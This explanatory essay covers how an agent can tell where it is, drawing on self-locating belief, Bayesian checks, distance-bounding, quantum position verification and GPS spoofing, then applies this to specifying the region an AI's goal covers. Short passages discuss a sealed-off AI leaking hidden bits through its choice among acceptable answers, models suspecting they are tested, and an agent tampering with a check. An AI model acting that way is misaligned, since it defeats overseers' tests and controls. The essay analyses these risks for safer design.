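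In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, davidad says his original plan assumed governments would make every powerful developer use AI safely, which he no longer thinks is politically feasible. He still thinks the technical side is possible. A sealed-off AI could work on problems with exactly one correct answer, such as designing a mask to a specification with perhaps 50 tiebreakers. The tiebreakers matter because the AI could use any freedom in its answer to send out something harmful. Its choice among 1,024 equally acceptable designs can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of hidden information, whereas if only one design is acceptable, the AI can only provide it or refuse.

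This comes close to checking everything outside a region by checking only at its edge, though someone still has to make sure that the specification asks for a harmless mask. By davidad's estimate, tasks that people could specify this tightly generate between 5 and 12 per cent of GDP.

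## How an agent could tell which region it is in

A machine whose task is to keep one workshop warm until noon has to know whether it is in that workshop and whether noon has passed. It can't learn this from a plan of the building, however detailed, because a plan doesn't show who is reading it. Philosophers call a belief self-locating if it is about where, when or who one is, rather than what the world is like.

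### Self-locating belief

An agent can know the complete history of its world and still not know its own place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the subject with cases from the philosopher John Perry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He also imagined Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in Stanford's library, who reads a biography of himself and a full account of the library and still doesn't know who or where he is. David Lewis went further and imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is.

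Lewis proposed replacing possible worlds with centred worlds, each consisting of a world, an individual and a time. He thought decision theory would otherwise need very little change, though he later acknowledged a difficulty about time. Under the standard rule for learning from evidence, an agent that becomes certain of something stays certain of it. A machine that is certain at 11.30 that it is not yet noon would therefore remain certain of this all afternoon and never stop heating the workshop. One repair is to match beliefs across days, so that an agent's confidence on Thursday that it rained yesterday starts from its confidence on Wednesday that it would rain that day.

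An agent also needs a rule for dividing its confidence among places that look the same. Suppose an engineer has a machine in her workshop. She tosses a fair coin and builds nine replicas of the workshop only if it lands tails, each with a copy of the machine that has the same memories and view. *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (Elga 2004) argues that an agent should give equal probability to places in one world that it can't tell apart. Each machine should therefore think that, if the coin landed tails, it has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the real workshop.

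Philosophers disagree about how likely the machine should think tails is. The self-sampling assumption leaves the probability at one half, so the chance of being in the real workshop is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The self-indication assumption weights each possibility by the number of agents it contains in the machine's situation. The machine could be in any of 11 places, one after heads and ten after tails. Two of these are the real workshop, so the chance that the machine is there is 2/11, or about 0.18. In *The Epistemological Mystique of Self-Locating Belief*, Bostrom explores three models for this kind of reasoning and finds that each has paradoxical results.

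### Why no test can separate identical situations

No test can help an agent distinguish two regions that start it in the same internal state and respond to any series of actions with the same observations. The agent's next action, and what it remembers afterwards, depend only on its internal state and its latest observation. Both are the same in the two regions at the first step, so the agent acts in the same way and moves to the same new state. The regions then give it the same next observation, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The agent therefore reaches the same conclusions in both regions.

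If chance plays a part, the two places need only produce the same observations with the same probabilities. Every test result r is then equally likely in both, and by Bayes's rule

P(here | r) / P(there | r) = [P(here) / P(there)] × [P(r | here) / P(r | there)]

The last factor is 1, so the test does not change the odds. A good replica is almost as hard to detect as a perfect one. If no event's probability is more than two percentage points higher in the workshop than in the replica, a test that always passes in the workshop passes at least 98 per cent of the time in the replica.

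The limit can be temporary. In the earlier example of a row of cells with two identical stretches, observers at the middle cell of each stretch have the same view for 50 steps. After that, influences from outside the stretches may make their views differ. An agent can therefore need information from outside both regions to tell which one it is in.

### What repeated checks can achieve

Most wrong places are not replicas, and ordinary checks rule them out quickly. Suppose the machine starts with even odds of being in the workshop. It has a check that always passes there and passes elsewhere with probability 0.1. After one pass, its confidence is

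0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

If the checks are independent, a few more passes bring the machine's confidence close to 1. But suppose that a machine in the wrong place faces a 1 per cent chance that the place imitates the right one on every check, and otherwise has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each check. The probability of n passes in the wrong place is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ, which never falls below 0.01.

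| Passes in a row | Confidence if no place imitates the checks | Confidence with a 1% chance of imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.902 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 1/1.01 ≈ 0.990 |

Repeated checks rule out places that pass by luck, but not places that always pass. Halving the chance of imitation would raise the ceiling on the agent's confidence to 0.995, which further checks could not do. Developers deliberately imitate real surroundings when they test AI systems, and some models' outputs include suspicions that they are being tested.

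### Timing a reply

An agent can reduce the chance of imitation with a check that is physically hard to fake. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, proposed a way for one party to put an upper limit on its distance from another. A verifier sends an unpredictable challenge and times the reply. Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, in *Security of Distance-Bounding*, give the formula

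d = c × (t − p) / 2

where c is the speed of light, t is the time for the round trip and p is the time the responder takes to work out its reply. If the reply arrives one microsecond after the challenge left, the signals have covered at most 300 metres in total, so the responder is within 150 metres.

The reply has to depend on the challenge, because otherwise a distant responder could send it early. The responder also has to calculate the reply very quickly. Avoine and colleagues mention a smart card that takes 100 milliseconds to reply, with a variation of 0.1 per cent. That variation is 0.1 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back.

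Response times can reveal that messages are being forwarded, which cryptography can't. In a story from the mathematician John Conway, someone who barely knows chess plays two grandmasters by post and forwards each one's moves to the other. The player will win one game or draw both. A thief can open a locked door in the same way, by forwarding its challenge to the real key in the owner's pocket and sending back the key's reply. The thief doesn't need to understand either message, but forwarding them takes time. The delay is detectable only if the lock and key communicate over a fast channel. If they used sound, the thief could forward the messages by radio without adding any delay.

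The machine in the workshop could use this method with a beacon bolted to the floor that holds a secret key. A correct reply within a microsecond would show that the beacon, or something with its key, was no more than 150 metres away. But this assumes the machine's clock is right. A replica that controlled the clock could stop it, forward the challenge to the real beacon, and restart the clock just before the reply arrived. The machine's clock readings are among its observations, so the earlier proof still applies.

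### Proving a position to others

An agent sometimes has to convince others of its location. For example, an overseer might want proof that a machine is in the workshop before allowing it to start. Suppose two trusted verifiers are 3 kilometres apart, which light covers in 10 microseconds, and a prover claims to be halfway between them. Each verifier sends the prover a random number at the same moment, and the correct reply depends on both numbers. An honest prover receives the numbers after 5 microseconds, and its replies reach the verifiers 5 microseconds later.

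Two cheats can produce the same result with nobody in the middle. Each is 3 microseconds from one verifier and 7 from the other. Each receives the nearer verifier's number after 3 microseconds, keeps a copy, and lets the number travel on. When the other number arrives after 7 microseconds, each cheat works out the correct reply and sends it to the nearer verifier, which receives it on time, after 10 microseconds.

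Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that, under standard assumptions, no classical protocol can verify a position securely against colluding cheats. This holds even if the cheats cannot solve hard mathematical problems, as Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues point out in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010). The 2009 paper does give secure protocols for cases where the cheats can store only part of what the verifiers send.

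Classical timing still has some use despite the proof. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, note that the cheaters must still be close enough to reply in time, which places them inside an ellipsoid around the two verifiers. That may be enough for an overseer who only needs to know that a machine is in the right city.

### Quantum position verification

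The cheats' method requires them to keep a number and also send it on, which they couldn't do with an unknown quantum state because it can't be copied. Buhrman and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which one verifier sends a particle that encodes a bit in one of two ways, and the other sends instructions for reading it. Reading it the wrong way gives a random answer. The cheat who receives the particle first doesn't yet know how to read it. If this cheat waits for the instructions, the answer will reach the far verifier too late, and if the cheat forwards the particle instead, the partner's answer will reach the near verifier too late.

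Buhrman and colleagues showed that cheats can escape this dilemma if they share entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated even at a distance. The cheats can use these particles to teleport quantum states to each other and begin acting on them before the usual messages arrive. They can break any position-verification scheme if they have enough entanglement. If they prepare none in advance, they have at most about a 0.89 probability of passing a round of the simple scheme, so their chance of passing 100 rounds is below 1 in 100,000.

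Lau and Lo (2010) had used shared entanglement to break several early schemes in *Insecurity of position-based quantum cryptography protocols against entanglement attacks*, where they also proposed a new scheme that they conjectured was secure. The general attack breaks that scheme too, but *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) describes the amount of entanglement the attack requires as too large for practical use. The best hope is therefore a scheme that is easy for an honest prover to carry out but that cheats could break only with far more entanglement than they are likely to have.

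Several groups have recently tested such schemes. In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026) located a prover to within 75 metres using verifiers 2 kilometres apart. The experiment used 40 ordinary bits in each challenge and ran two million rounds a second. Cheats need more entanglement as the number of ordinary bits grows, and the paper's formula puts the threshold for a successful attack at 40/4 − 5 = 5 quantum bits per round.

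Kavuri and colleagues used verifiers 195 metres apart and did not have to trust any of the quantum equipment. They narrowed the prover's position along the line between the verifiers to a stretch 2.47 times shorter than the best classical method could. The version they tested is secure only against cheats who share almost no entanglement before each trial. Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*, used commercially available parts and 22 minutes of data to verify a prover about 60 metres away. Their scheme tolerates photon loss on the way to the verifier, a major obstacle over longer distances. In the experiment, they assumed that cheats would attack each round independently and with limited computing resources.

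### Learning one's own position

These protocols protect trusted verifiers from a lying prover. An agent trying to find out where it is has a different problem, because its surroundings may be faked. Even with a perfect quantum protocol, the verifiers would learn where the agent was, but the agent would still have to trust the message reporting their verdict.

Satellite navigation shows how hard this is to secure. A receiver calculates its position from when signals from at least four satellites arrive. A digital signature can show that a message came from a satellite, but not how long it took to arrive. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) delayed genuine signals by different amounts and made a receiver report a position almost 4,000 kilometres from the true one. They used ordinary signals because commercial receivers couldn't yet check signatures,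 but they left the messages unchanged. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, Europe's Galileo system has authenticated its messages since July 2025 and is preparing a service to authenticate the signals used for measuring distance.

Learning the time has the same weakness. Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, proved that no protocol with signals in only one direction is secure. A signal's apparent travel time is

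clock reading on arrival − time sent = delay − clock error

where the clock error is how far the agent's clock is behind. Suppose a signal leaves at noon and arrives when the agent's clock shows 70 milliseconds past. The delay may have been 70 milliseconds, with the clock correct. It may also have been 170 milliseconds, with the clock 100 milliseconds slow. The agent sees the same thing in both cases. Narula and Humphreys show that detecting such delays requires measuring a round trip, though this isn't sufficient by itself.

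People find their way around despite all this, mostly because nobody is trying to mislead them, but that isn't always the case. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on Georgia Tech research into false satellite signals at sea. An agent can protect itself by combining sources that are hard to fake at the same time, such as a timed beacon, a satellite fix and the view from a window. This lowers the chance that one deceiver controls everything the agent observes, but doesn't eliminate it.

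### Three ways to specify the region

How much it matters whether the agent can tell which region it is in depends on how the designer specifies the region. The simplest specification is "the room I am in", and *Locality of goals* similarly centres its ball on the system. The agent then doesn't have to identify anything, and a machine in a replica of the room will keep the replica warm. This helps a tester, because the machine has no reason to behave differently in the replica than in the real room.

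An agent with the goal of keeping "the room I am in" warm can succeed by walking into a room that is already warm. Two copies of the agent in different rooms have different goals, even though the same words describe both, and they may compete for one heater. A goal about "today" has a similar problem, because Monday's agent has no reason to avoid leaving a mess for Tuesday's. The designer could specify "the room I was in when I started", but the agent would then have to rely on its memory, and a replica can have the same memory.

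The second specification picks out the region by description, such as "the workshop at 12 Mill Lane". All copies of the machine then share one goal, and moving a copy doesn't change its goal. The description may fit two places or none, for example if someone builds a second workshop at the same address or demolishes the first. The machine may also be outside the region, in which case nothing it does nearby will help achieve the goal.

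This uncertainty may not affect what the machine should do. Suppose switching on the heater is worth g if the machine is in the workshop and makes no difference to its goal otherwise. If p is the machine's probability of being in the workshop, the expected gain is p × g, which is positive whenever p is above zero. The machine should switch on the heater whether p is 0.55 or 0.18, so it doesn't need to choose between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions.

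The probability becomes important if acting in the wrong place does harm. If the harm is k, acting is worthwhile only when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × k, or

p > k / (g + k)

If the harm is nine times the gain, the machine needs a confidence above 0.9. If the harm is 199 times the gain, it needs a confidence above 0.995, which it can't reach because a 1 per cent chance of imitation limits its confidence to 0.99. A goal that covers only the workshop gives no weight to this harm, so the designer has to add that weight.

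One way to do so is the third specification, under which the agent pursues its goal only after a check and otherwise does nothing. This prevents most mistakes in the wrong place, but someone who can imitate the check can still make the agent act there, and someone can stop it in the right place just by jamming the beacon. Doing nothing must also be safe, so the check should come before the agent picks up anything heavy or lights a furnace.

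The agent may also have a reason to tamper with the check. Suppose doing nothing scores 0, and the agent expects to score 0.6 if the check passes. It then gains 0.6 by forcing a pass. If doing nothing scored 1, it would gain by making the check fail. The path-specific objectives described earlier might fix this by scoring every plan using the result the check would have had without the agent's interference.

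| Goal | What the agent does in a perfect replica | How the goal can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The room I am in | Warms the replica | The agent moves to an easier room |
| The workshop at 12 Mill Lane | Acts as if in the workshop, if its goal counts no harm elsewhere | The description fits the wrong place |
| This workshop, if a check passes | Acts, because the check passes | The agent or someone else tampers with the check |

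### The cost of certainty

A reader of *Locality of goals* pointed out that even a modest goal becomes enormous if the agent has to be certain of achieving it. Someone who wants to eat an ice cream could search their entire future light cone and never rule out that a magician or a virtual reality machine had deceived them. An agent that has to be certain of its location faces the same problem. Each independent check in the earlier example removes only about nine tenths of the remaining doubt, so an agent that maximises its confidence always has a reason to run another.

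A machine's uncertainty about its location doesn't change the region that its goal is about, but it can change what the machine does. The machine might turn its surroundings into instruments for confirming where it is, like the agent that burned a region of the Bit Universe for fuel.

The reader suggested measuring locality by how far the system must look to know, with probability above p, that it has succeeded. A designer can use the same idea to limit the search. With a threshold of 0.98 and a 1 per cent chance of imitation, the system can act after two passes. If it is in the wrong place, it will get two passes and act by mistake about 2 per cent of the time.

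The threshold has to be a rule for when to stop checking. If the goal were instead "be at least 98 per cent confident", the machine could start checking whether it had calculated its confidence correctly, which would restart the search. A threshold also needs a limit on the number of checks. With a threshold of 0.995, the machine in the example would pass every check and go on checking forever. A limit of five checks would end the search, and the machine would then do nothing.

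The harm from a mistake should determine the threshold, which is k / (g + k). If the threshold is higher than any practical check can reach, the designer can look for a check that is harder to fake or give the machine a task that does less damage in the wrong region.
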